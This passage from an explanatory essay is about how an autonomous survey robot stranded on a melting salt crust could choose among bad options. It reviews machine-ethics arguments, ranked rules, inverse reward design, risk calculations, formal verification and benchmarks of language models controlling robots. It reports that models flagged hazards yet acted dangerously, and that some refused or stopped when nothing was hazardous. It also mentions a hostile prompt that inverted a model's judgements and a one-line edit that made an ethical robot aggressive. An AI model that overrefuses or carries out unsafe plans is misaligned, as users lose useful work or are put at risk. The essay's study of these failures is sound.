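Eight philosophers and roboticists replied to them in separate contributions to one paper, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). One of the eight, Adam Poulsen, agrees that safe design should come first. He wants care robots to be explicit ethical agents because patients have different values and a robot may have to adapt to each patient. A surgical robot, by contrast, could injure a patient if it changed its actions for ethical reasons during an operation. For robots far from personal interaction with people, Poulsen holds that "all that needs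 to be considered is safety", which good design can ensure.

Poulsen's reason for the exception applies well to a survey robot at Saturn's distance, which has no personal interaction with people. It has no patient whose wishes it must learn. People on Earth can decide before launch how much the brine, the evidence and the robot matter, so the robot does not need to work out values for itself.

"Safe" has no single meaning when the things the robot should protect conflict. Suppose that reversing gives the robot a better chance of survival, but another route is less likely to contaminate the brine. An instruction to act safely does not settle which route to take. The robot needs to know whose safety comes first and use that to compare the routes. Safe design can include such a ranking, but a robot that applies it is doing what Moor's explicit agents do.

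Poulsen's design for care robots combines flexible decisions with fixed safety rules. An autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user steer, out of respect for the user's independence, but take back control before a collision, because safety always overrides the more flexible decision. Similarly, the survey robot could have some freedom to choose a route while a fixed prohibition stopped it from deliberately drilling into the brine.

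### What is wrong with freezing

Designers could program a robot to freeze whenever it faces a moral question. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the reply, objects that such a machine would not function autonomously and would be less attractive to use. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit raised a similar doubt about a machine that hands the decision to people whenever all its options might harm someone.

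This objection is weak if it is only that the machine is not autonomous enough. New Horizons stopped and signaled for help, and its team still got nearly everything they wanted from the flyby. A robot that freezes can be very useful as long as moral questions are rare and waiting is harmless. But if the survey robot freezes, it sinks into the brine. The objection holds in that case because freezing does damage, however we define autonomy.

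Ben Byford points out that a robot with only built-in safety features may do nothing when a situation is ambiguous or not covered by its code. Byford thinks ethical reasoning may lead to a better response than doing nothing. The warning applies directly to a survey robot that has no rule for ground that softens beneath it.

The proposed remedy is less convincing. Byford offers no test of it, and much of what the survey robot lacks is factual knowledge that no ethical principle can provide, such as whether the crust behind it will hold. Alejandro Rosas makes a related point about Corti in the same paper. Corti would have to recognise heart attacks reliably before anyone could let it send an ambulance by itself. Because that task is so narrow, it could then follow built-in rules and would not need to reason about ethics.

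In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz gives a more detailed argument against relying on built-in limits. He starts with a robot that has a rule to perform a certain action in a certain situation. Its designers add a check that blocks the action if it is on a list of forbidden ones. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so they add inaction to the list and have the robot choose the best permitted action. But if every option is on the list, the robot has no permitted action to choose. The designers could let it pick the action it rates as most useful, but that may not be the least harmful one unless the rating takes moral harm into account.

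Scheutz gives the example of a care robot that must consult a supervisor before giving any medication. A patient in severe pain asks for a drug that the robot knows would be harmless. The wireless connection is down, so the robot has to either break the rule or let the patient suffer.

The survey robot is also cut off from its supervisors, and a ban on any risk of contamination would rule out all three of its options. Scheutz concludes that robots need something like human moral competence, though he acknowledges that nobody yet knows what that consists of. His argument supports only the more modest conclusion that the list of forbidden actions needs an instruction for cases in which every option is bad, and designers can add one. The survey robot already has such an instruction, which is to take the option with the least risk if none is below the contamination limit. To follow it, the robot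 has to compare options by what they endanger, but it does not need empathy or a human sense of right and wrong.

Scheutz would answer that a robot often lacks the figures for such a comparison and cannot get them in time. This is a serious problem for the survey robot, which has never measured how much weight the crust can bear. But any method of choosing, including human judgement, has the same problem.

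### Doubts about using explicit agents

Alan Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots in the laboratory, is sceptical about using explicit ethical agents in the real world. In the 2019 reply, he wrote that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed, but this is out of date because language models have made it common for software to discuss and apply ethical principles. His concern about security still applies. In one experiment, he and Dieter Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code, which was possible because its ethical rules took up only a few lines. Winfield would want explicit ethical agents to be verified to tougher standards than other robots.

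The survey robot's ranking is also short, and one wrong entry could put finishing the survey above protecting the brine. A hacker could introduce such an error, but so could the robot's own team, just as the New Horizons team's commands sent that spacecraft into safe mode. Designers can reduce the risk by storing the ranking where the driving software cannot change it and by checking it against separate copies. Replacing the ranking with a fixed escape rule would not remove the risk, since an error could corrupt that rule too. But a short ranking is much easier to check than a large model that forms its own moral judgements, which is a good reason to keep such a model from changing the robot's priorities.

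Ethical disagreement is another reason for caution. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who support explicit ethical agents, would not let a machine act alone in a domain where people disagree about what it should do. The survey robot can meet this condition for its main decision, because the leading views about alien microbes all support keeping Earth's microbes out of unexplored brine. If people disagreed about how to rank the goods the robot must protect, the Andersons' condition would count against sending it.

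Some philosophers object that a machine cannot be a moral agent, but the survey robot's designers do not have to settle this. Any microbes in the brine would be equally well protected whatever the robot's reasons for staying out. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that artificial agents cannot act for the right reasons, even if they behave as a virtuous person would. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* quotes a less demanding definition from Beavers, in which a moral agent is one that "does the right thing morally, however determined".

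Safe design should govern nearly everything the survey robot does. The robot should park if parking is stable, and ask for instructions if an answer can arrive before the harm does. When it can do neither, a modest version of Scheutz's argument still holds, which is that the robot needs some way to compare bad options by what they endanger. It can use the ranking that people approved before launch, which it cannot revise. It still lacks an estimate of how likely each option is to damage each of the goods in that ranking.

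## Choose between options that nobody listed in advance

To compare its three options, the survey robot needs an estimate of what would happen under each. Suppose its software simulates the crust using a soil model that engineers built for other ground, and produces the chances below. These figures, like the others in the case, are invented.

| Option | Chance of breaking through | Chance of contaminating native life |
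|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 100% | 5% |
| Reverse | 15% | 0.75% |
| Drive on | 40% | 2% |

The last column assumes a 5% chance that the brine is inhabited, and that the robot would contaminate any habitat it broke into.

Researchers have proposed several ways to turn predictions like these into a choice. They range from ranked rules, which engineers tried out in software for unmanned aircraft in the 2010s, to asking a language model.

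### Ranked rules

Isaac Asimov imagined a robot stuck between its rules in the 1942 short story "Runaround". Two men on Mercury need selenium to keep their life support running, and one of them sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Speedy's rules are to protect people first, obey orders second and protect itself third. But the man gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's self-protection because the robot was expensive. Near the pool, where Speedy is in danger, self-protection outweighs the order. Farther away, the order outweighs self-protection, so Speedy runs in circles at the distance where the two balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which triggers the first rule, to protect people.

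Speedy gets stuck because its rules act as weights that vary with distance. Under a strict ranking, the order would have come before self-preservation at every distance, and Speedy would have reached the pool or broken down on the way.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a strict ranking into prototype software for an unmanned aircraft. In normal operation the aircraft follows plans that already obey the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or a plan has not worked, the software asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the software chooses like this:

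1. It finds the most serious concern that each plan might violate, and prefers the plan for which this is least serious.
2. If plans tie, it prefers the one that violates fewer concerns of that rank.
3. If they still tie, it compares the next rank down.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. If it turns left, it may damage itself and the runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff. If it continues straight, it may hit an aircraft with people on board. The ranking puts damage to the aircraft itself lowest, then airport equipment, then people on the ground, then manned aircraft, so the software turns left.

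In another scenario, a second aircraft approaches head-on. The software turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The software never repeats a plan that has failed, so it turns left, which breaks a minor rule. When that fails too, it returns to base. A ban on repeating failed plans might have stopped Speedy from circling.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the aircraft violates a concern only if its remaining plans are at least as bad. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), a later paper, adds that the aircraft's choice is the most ethical one "to the best of its beliefs". The proof does not cover false beliefs or a bad ranking. The code printed in the earlier paper for the brake failure lists the four ranks in reverse. This is presumably a misprint, because an aircraft using those ranks would have driven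 straight at the manned aircraft.

The method gives the survey robot the wrong answer because it records only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely the violation is. All three of the robot's options might contaminate the brine, spoil evidence and destroy the robot. Staying and reversing also give up the rest of the survey, so driving on ranks first with one fewer possible violation, even though it is almost three times as likely as reversing to break the crust.

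The aircraft's designers also had to say what each general concern means in each phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left could injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues suggest that local software could define for the aircraft what counts as a violation in unfamiliar settings. An airport could provide such software, but nobody can provide it on a world that no one has visited.

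Later systems make rankings more flexible. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) sorts values into layers, so designers do not have to rank every value against every other. In the basic version, an action scores 1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it goes against and 0 otherwise. The software can add up the scores within a layer, and it moves to a lower layer only if there is a tie. Badea notes that the scores could also be fractions. If the survey robot used the chance of contamination as a negative score, reversing would get −0.0075, driving on −0.02 and staying −0.05. Reversing would win in the top layer, so a ranking that takes probabilities into account can work for the robot.

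### Simulating the consequences first

A robot can get its predictions by simulating each action before taking it. Alan Winfield describes an early version in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The robot carried a simulation of itself and its surroundings and used it to predict what would happen to itself and to anyone nearby. If a person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose an action safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that was safest for the person, even if that meant a collision.

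Winfield's team tested this with small robots on a floor where they had marked out an imaginary hole. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, played the part of a person walking towards it. In every trial, the first robot left its route and moved into the second robot's path, which made the second robot turn away.

The team then added a third robot, so that two "people" were heading for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved both 3 times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times. In the runs where it saved neither, it had time to save one. Videos showed that it started towards one, detected the other, changed course and arrived too late to save either.

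Altogether the robot saved 22 of the 66. If it had picked one at random and stuck with that choice, it should have saved at least 33. Winfield's team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But the robot could have done better without an answer to the ethical question, because it only needed a way to break ties and keep to its decision.

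The survey robot could dither in the same way. Each new picture will change its estimates a little, and if two options are almost equally good, it might reverse, drive forwards and reverse again, warming the same patch of salt. Designers can prevent this by having it change course only when another option is better by a fixed margin. The margin should be larger than the usual noise in the estimates, but small enough that the robot still responds if the crust starts to crack behind it.

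A margin does not help if the simulation is wrong. Winfield's team gave their robot the hole's location, but the survey robot's hole is under the salt, and before the crust gave way, the robot's soil model would have predicted that a parked robot stays where it is. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) later studied the simulation method with formal verification, which can show that software picks the best of the predicted outcomes but not that the predictions are true.

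### Weighing risk against scientific value

A robot that only avoided danger would never leave its landing site, so planners for planetary rovers also have to consider what the rover might learn. *An Approach to Science and Risk-Aware Planetary Rover Exploration* (Candela and Wettergreen, 2022) presents a method that estimates both risk and scientific return, then looks for routes that increase the return while keeping the risk within bounds.

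They measure scientific value by how much a rover could reduce its uncertainty about the minerals around it, in bits. If a rock is equally likely to be either of two minerals, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the rover is already 90% sure which of the two a rock is, the uncertainty is only about 0.47 bits, so a measurement that settles the question is worth about twice as much at the first rock. They estimate risk with a model that predicts wheel slip from the shape of the ground and the type of material.

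Candela and Wettergreen tested the method by running a simulated rover on real Mars data with different levels of acceptable risk. Candela says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Balancing risk and reward in planetary exploration* (2022) that the rover still made interesting discoveries in the high-risk runs. The same article reports that in 2013 the university's test rover Zoë decided on its own to drill into the soil of Chile's Atacama Desert and found unusual, highly specialised microbes.

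More recently, Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025) programmed a rover with competing hypotheses about how a field site had formed and gave it instruments to measure the evidence, as described in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*. A rover like this can look for measurements that would help decide between the hypotheses, as a geologist would.

The survey robot's risk estimates tend to be unreliable in the same places that are scientifically valuable. A planner that rewards the rover for reducing uncertainty will send it to the ground it knows least about, where the slip model is also most likely to be wrong. For example, a salt crust over liquid brine would be one of the most interesting places on the map, but a slip model would probably rate it as safe because it is flat and looks firm. Designers can reduce this problem by raising the estimated risk wherever novelty detection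 flags the ground as unfamiliar, although this won't help if the salt looks ordinary.

The method also counts only the risk to the rover. Before the rover could use it to decide about the brine, designers would have to add the harm the rover might do.

### Inverse reward design

Engineers often give a robot its goal as a set of weights, such as a small penalty for every metre it drives and a larger one for loose sand. They choose weights that produce good behaviour on the kinds of ground they have in mind. If they have not thought of salt, there will be no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the weights literally will treat salt as harmless.

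Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the stated weights as evidence of what its designers want. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. The robot can then work backwards to the goals that the designers might have had:

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

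Here s is the stated set of weights and w is a possible set of true ones. P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. φ lists the average amount of each kind of ground that a robot following s would cross in the training environment, and w·φ is the score this behaviour would get if w were the true goal. A higher β means more trust in the designers' skill. Z(w) corrects for goals that would give almost any behaviour a high score. A possible goal is more likely if the stated weights would have served it well in the places the designers had in mind.

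Suppose a rover's designers take off 1 point for every metre it drives and 3 more for every metre of loose sand, and their training environment has no salt. No route there crosses salt, so the entry for salt in φ is always zero, and the weight for salt affects neither w·φ nor Z(w). The stated weights therefore fit equally well whether the designers wanted to add half a point for every metre of salt, add nothing or take off 5 points.

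The rover now has to choose between a direct route across 10 metres of salt and a 25-metre detour over firm ground:

| True weight for a metre of salt | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −5 | −25 |
| 0 | −10 | −25 |
| −5 | −60 | −25 |

A rover that takes the stated weights literally uses the middle row and crosses the salt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score. The worst case is −60 for the direct route and −25 for the detour. The rover therefore takes the detour, even though nobody told it to avoid salt.

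They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. On the test map, 5% of the squares were lava, for which the designer had set no weight. When the software had a separate label for each kind of ground, the robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the weights literally often drove through it.

In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided the lava if the designers had defined the goal directly on those numbers. When a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, both this robot and one that took the weights literally did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. It also made it harder for the robot using inverse reward design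 to work out which goals, expressed in the 50 numbers, would fit the designers' weights, and how uncertain to be about them. A classifier could also mislead the survey robot by labeling the salt crust as firm ground, because the robot would then have no reason to doubt the weight it uses.

Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A mapping robot that planned this way would have to avoid much of the unfamiliar ground it was sent to map. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask its designers follow-up questions, which a distant robot can do only before launch or when it has time to wait for a reply.

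Another difficulty is that a worst-case score has to be measured against a baseline. One option that "Inverse Reward Design" considers is to give the robot's starting position a score of zero. A robot that is very unsure of its goal then tends to stay where it is. The paper calls this desirable, and it is in Lavaland, where nothing happens to a robot that stands still. But the survey robot is on a melting crust, where staying still is the only option certain to fail. In the paper's trials, comparing each route with the robot's typical behaviour in training gave the best results.

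Inverse reward design would have been most useful before the survey robot drove onto the salt. Once the robot is sinking, its main uncertainty is whether the crust will hold, and the method can't help with that because it deals only with uncertainty about goals.

### Asking a language model

A language model can respond to a situation that nobody described in advance or wrote a rule for, and explain its choice. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tested this kind of judgement on dilemmas from science fiction. They had a model recall moments in 824 novels, films, television series and science books when a robot or an AI made an important decision, then generate 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from those moments. Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including "Runaround".

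The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three people agreed. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to judge the same answers with and without a written list of rules, called a "constitution". They repeated the test with a hostile prompt that told the model to swap good and bad.

| Source of the judgement | Agreement with people | Agreement under the hostile prompt |
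|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the original stories | 21.2% | not applicable |
| Random guessing | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without a constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| With an amended version of Asimov's three laws | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| With 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

With the amended laws, the model's judgments differed from people's on only eight of the 189 answers. The long constitution protected the model best from the hostile prompt, but at more than 300,000 characters, it is too long for most people to check. The rise in agreement from 79.4% to 95.8% probably overstates the value of the rules, because without a constitution the model had to classify answers as desirable or undesirable, which is harder than checking whether they break a given rule.

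Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model already knew the stories, and that the answers everybody agrees on are likely to be the easier ones. Judging an answer is also different from controlling a robot. Newer tests examine this difference, and their results are less reassuring.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that tests whether models understand physical danger and obey the limits of a particular robot's body. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and smaller models typically did worse than larger ones. According to *ARC* (2026), Google released a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

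*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on planning tasks with unstated dangers. In one, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. A program checked whether each plan reached the goal and whether it caused harm. On the hard tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Even for the safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, almost one in five workable plans was dangerous.

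The test also measured planning and danger avoidance separately. Between the 3-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger model produced more safe plans mainly because more of its plans worked. Developers have since released better models, so the percentages are out of date, but designers should still measure the two abilities separately.

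*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six recent models on eleven tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous to follow. In one task, a robot has to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt first described the scene and asked each model what a robot should do, then gave the model increasingly direct control, ending with a simulated robot arm. The rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in conversation to 47% with the arm. In 73% of all dangerous episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

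Alt concludes that text-based safety tests do not predict how a model will behave when it controls a robot. The results support this for the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. The two GPT models never exceeded 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

The difference matters because the survey robot would have to wait for a reply from any model in a data centre on Earth. It needs a model that can run on its own computer, and power limits will favour a small one. In Alt's test, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small by current standards, had the highest rate of dangerous actions in every setting. A company could license a better model for use on board, but it might still be too large.

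SayDo also rewards a response that would not keep the survey robot safe. In the dangerous version of each task, the only safe course is to decline and tell a person, but the survey robot sinks if it declines to move. A good score on SayDo would not show that a model can pick the least harmful of three dangerous options, so designers would need a separate test for that.

Language models are better suited to proposing options than to making the final choice. Dennis and colleagues' aircraft software relied on a separate planner for new plans, and they had to write simple stand-ins for that planner. A language model could now supply those plans. When Claude planned two drives for Perseverance in December 2025, JPL checked the plans with a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. On the salt crust, a model might suggest backing out at an angle to avoid the weakened tracks, or heading for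 a nearby rock. A separate program could then estimate the risks of each suggestion and choose using the ranking that people approved before launch.

### Calculating the survey robot's best option

To compare the three options with numbers, the robot needs a cost for each outcome. Let losing the robot cost 1 and contaminating a living habitat cost C. Finishing the survey is worth 0.5, which the robot can gain only by driving on without breaking through. If p is the chance of breaking through, the expected losses are:

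- p × (1 + 0.05C) for staying or reversing;
- p × (1 + 0.05C) − (1 − p) × 0.5 for driving on.

The 0.05 is the chance that the brine is inhabited. The result depends on how much people care about contamination:

| Option | C = 0 | C = 4 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 1.00 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Reverse | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Drive on | 0.10 | 0.18 | 2.10 |

If contamination doesn't matter, the robot should drive on, because the chance of finishing the survey slightly outweighs the extra danger. If contamination is a hundred times as bad as losing the robot, it should reverse. The better choice changes from driving on to reversing at C = 4.

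Designers therefore don't need an exact value for C. People who think contaminating a living world is 10 times as bad as losing a robot and people who think it is 10,000 times as bad can agree that the robot should reverse. They also don't need to agree on the chance that the brine is inhabited, because the robot should reverse whenever that chance multiplied by C is more than 0.2. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 5%, the robot should still reverse as long as C is more than 200.

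The ranking with fixed limits that the designers chose before launch also leads the robot to reverse, without using C. All three options exceed the contamination limit of 1 in 10,000, so the robot takes the one with the lowest chance of contamination.

The probabilities are less certain than the losses assigned to each outcome, because they come from a soil model built for different ground. Suppose the worst case is that reversing fails half the time and driving on fails 80% of the time. With C = 100, the expected losses rise to 3.0 for reversing and 4.7 for driving on, compared with 6 for staying still. On these figures, reversing would have the lowest expected loss by 0.5 to 0.7 even if contamination counted as no loss.

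This comparison assumes that if the crust is weaker than expected, it is weaker in both directions, which may be false. The robot has already driven over the salt behind it and warmed it, so the model's predictions could be accurate for the crust ahead but wrong for the tracks. If reversing fails half the time and driving on fails 40% of the time, the loss is 3.0 for reversing and 2.1 for driving on, so the robot should drive on. At that failure rate for driving on, reversing is better only when its own chance of failure is below 35%.

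Reversing is still the better choice if the robot cannot tell which of these cases it is in. It would lose at most 0.9 more by reversing than by driving on, but it could lose 3.8 more by driving on if the crust ahead is the weak part. Comparing possible regrets is more useful here than looking only at the worst case for each option, because under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions every option is certain to fail, all three losses are 6, and the robot has no basis for a choice.

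### When to prefer an action the robot can undo

When a robot does not trust its estimates, a natural rule is to prefer actions it can undo. This makes sense if the robot may later learn something that would change its decision, and can wait for that information without much harm. A rover that stops in front of a strange patch of ground can still cross it tomorrow, after the ground team has seen the pictures, but if it drives onto the patch now, it may not be able to get back.

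The calculation for the survey robot left out this advantage because it counted the rest of the survey as lost if the robot reverses. But once the robot is on firm ground, it can park safely until the ground team replies, and people may find another way round the salt. If the robot has more than about a 12% chance of finishing the survey later without further risk, reversing is better than driving on even when C = 0.

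The rule keeps a robot from moving if its software treats waiting as something it can always undo. The lunar rover planner must confirm every condition for an irreversible action before allowing it. The survey robot cannot confirm that the crust will hold in either direction, so this planner would block both reversing and driving on, and the robot would stay parked until its wheels reached the brine.

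Designers can avoid the trap by having the robot evaluate waiting like any other action, with its own harm time. On stable ground, waiting has no harm time and is usually the best option. On the crust, the robot cannot undo any of its three options once they go wrong, so preferring reversible actions doesn't help it choose, and it has to compare expected losses.

A robot can also be too cautious on safe ground. Alt found that the safest models in SayDo sometimes refused or stopped to ask when there was no hazard. In a kitchen, this wastes a few seconds, but a survey robot that stopped to ask about every unfamiliar patch would lose hours or days each time and map very little. The robot should therefore prefer reversible actions more strongly when the possible loss is large, and set this preference aside when it has good evidence that the ground is safe.

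Even if no option is fully reversible, the robot can often learn something from a small first step, such as reversing a few centimetres and measuring whether it sinks faster. Suppose reversing is equally likely to have a 15% or a 50% chance of failure, driving on has a 40% chance, and the short test would show which figure for reversing is right. Without the test, the robot should reverse, with an expected loss of 1.95. With the test, it would reverse if the figure is 15% and drive on if it is 50%, which lowers the expected loss to 1.5. The test is worth making if its chance of breaking the crust is below 10%.

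The survey robot therefore reverses in short steps and measures how far it has sunk after each one. It changes direction only if the crust behind it proves clearly weaker than the crust ahead, and it stops when it reaches ground where it no longer sinks.

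## Test the robot before launch and widen its freedom in steps

The survey robot now has a way to choose between bad options, but the space agency still has to decide whether to launch it. No test can include a situation that nobody has thought of, so the agency can only ask for evidence that the robot behaves acceptably in situations its designers did not prepare it for.

Counting successful trials gives limited evidence. If a robot fails in a share p of situations, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. A robot that passes 300 trials in a row therefore probably fails less than 1% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the figure COSPAR uses for contamination, it would have to pass about 30,000 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials.

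Engineers can also use proofs to check every case in a model, and field trials to expose the robot to things nobody has modeled.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property. In one common method, model checking, a tool checks whether any state the program can reach breaks the property. It covers every sequence of events that its model allows, whereas a test covers only some.

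Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulated Curiosity a decision-making program and had it patrol four points on a map. The rover was supposed to skip any point with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. They wrote the program in a language that explicitly represents what the rover believes, wants and intends, so that a model checker could examine its reasoning. One property they proved was, in simplified notation:

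□(do(move to A) → ◇ believe(at A))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so the formula means that whenever the program orders a drive to point A, it will eventually believe that the rover is at A. This rules out a program that gives the order and then waits forever. But the property can hold even if the rover has not moved. If the rover measures distance by counting wheel turns and its wheels spin in loose sand, the program will still come to believe that the rover has arrived.

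Engineers could try to prove that the rover really reaches A, but they would need a model of the wheels, soil and sensors, and the proof would hold only for soil that behaves like the model. The proof would depend on assumptions that only measurement can check, however much of the world they modeled.

Cardoso and colleagues used other tools for other parts of the rover. They proved that the rover does not select an action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and that it is never at point B while the radiation there is too high. They also checked that every command sent to the arm eventually gets a result. They assumed that the map was known and the battery had enough power.

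To connect the proofs to the running system, they added runtime monitors, small programs that check messages while the rover works. In one proof, conditions count as fine if wind and radiation are both below 5 on the simulation's scale. A monitor checks that the actual readings are positive and that the software classifies them the same way. Monitors can stay on after launch, but they check only assumptions that somebody has written down. The survey robot's designers never thought about whether salt keeps its strength under a warm robot, so they would not have written that assumption down.

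The survey robot's rule for choosing is simple enough to verify. When every option exceeds the contamination limit, the robot must pick an option a* such that

c(a*) ≤ c(a) for every option a

where c is the estimated chance of contamination. If the software rounds each estimate to one of 100 levels, three options give a million combinations, and a tool can check them all. Such a proof would catch a mistake like the reversed ranking in the code that Dennis and colleagues printed, provided engineers wrote the property separately from the code. It would not show whether reversing really has a 0.75% chance of contaminating life.

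### The fault that appeared in flight on Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent experiment shows that testing can miss faults in the software itself. On 17 May 1999, the program took command of Deep Space 1, nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, for a test planned to last 48 hours, according to NASA JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*. It ran the probe for almost a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. The probe was safe, but the next morning the team noticed that the program had not ordered the ion engine to shut down. SpaceDaily reported that the part of the program that issues commands had stopped, although other parts were still running.

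The cause was a timing error between two parts of the program that exchanged information. One part checks whether an event has happened and, if it has not, waits for a signal. If the event happens in the tiny gap between the check and the wait, the signal comes too early and the program waits forever.

Ordinary tests easily miss errors like this. If an error occurs on average once in 1,000 hours of operation, 300 hours of testing have only a 26% chance of revealing it. A model checker can find it much more reliably because it tries every order of events, including the unlikely ones.

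NASA researchers had used a model checker on another part of Remote Agent in 1997 and found five timing errors. After the fault in flight, a second team applied the method to the suspect code and soon found the cause. The error had the same form as one of the earlier ones but was in a neighbouring part of the program that the first team had not checked. Engineers who find an error in one place should look for the same pattern everywhere else. Cardoso and colleagues later used an extended version of the model checker that NASA developed as a result of this work.

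NASA JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that the team judged it safe to continue without an immediate fix. They asked Remote Agent for a new plan and let it fly the probe for six more hours. The delay did little harm because Deep Space 1 could coast while people worked out what had happened.

The same fault on the salt crust would leave the survey robot parked until it sank. The robot needs a watchdog, a simple separate timer that restarts the decision program if the program stops responding. With a ten-minute limit, the robot would sink about 3 millimetres before the restart.

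In a 2012 talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Ron Garret called the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster". By then, no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control again. A fault that does almost no harm to a mission can still turn people against autonomy, which is a practical reason to begin with freedoms where people expect failures and can correct them.

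### What a week in the desert can show

In March 2026, JPL tested a prototype rover called ERNEST in the Colorado Desert in Southern California. The rover is 1.2 metres long and has four wheels that it can lift over obstacles. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026), it covered about 26 kilometres in 37 hours of driving over seven days. Its top speed of 1 kilometre an hour was about ten times that of Curiosity and Perseverance.

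The team drove the rover by day and night, and at dawn and dusk, when long shadows resemble those near the Moon's poles. Issa Nesnas, who led the tests, said they were helping to refine the driving hardware and the autonomy software. The team wants to show that it could build a rover twice as large for a long-distance lunar mission.

These results are useful because ERNEST's software had to handle, for hours at a time, real shadows, real ground and the robot's own mechanical behaviour, which simulations often get wrong. The distance is also more than half of what Perseverance has driven on Mars.

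But engineers walked behind the rover, and JPL describes their intervention as minimal, which suggests the rover had some help. For a robot that will work alone, the number of interventions and the reason for each matter more than the distance driven. Even 26 kilometres without help would be weak evidence about rare problems, because a rover that needed help once every 9 kilometres on average would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without any.

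Engineers also expected to find these conditions on the Moon. To test how the robot responds to surprise, a separate team should prepare hazards that its developers do not know about, such as a crust over wet ground, a camera that slowly drifts out of focus, or a map with a false slope. Once the developers have seen a hazard and adjusted the software, the testers need a new one. The survey robot would also need trials where stopping makes things worse, because a robot that passes every trial by stopping would fail on the salt.

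### General AI models and consistency

A general AI model could help the survey robot interpret pictures or suggest ways off the crust. Such models are trained on descriptions of far more situations than any team could write rules for. On a remote robot, though, how often a model makes simple mistakes matters more than what it can do at its best.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, such as counting objects in four similar pictures. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

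| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

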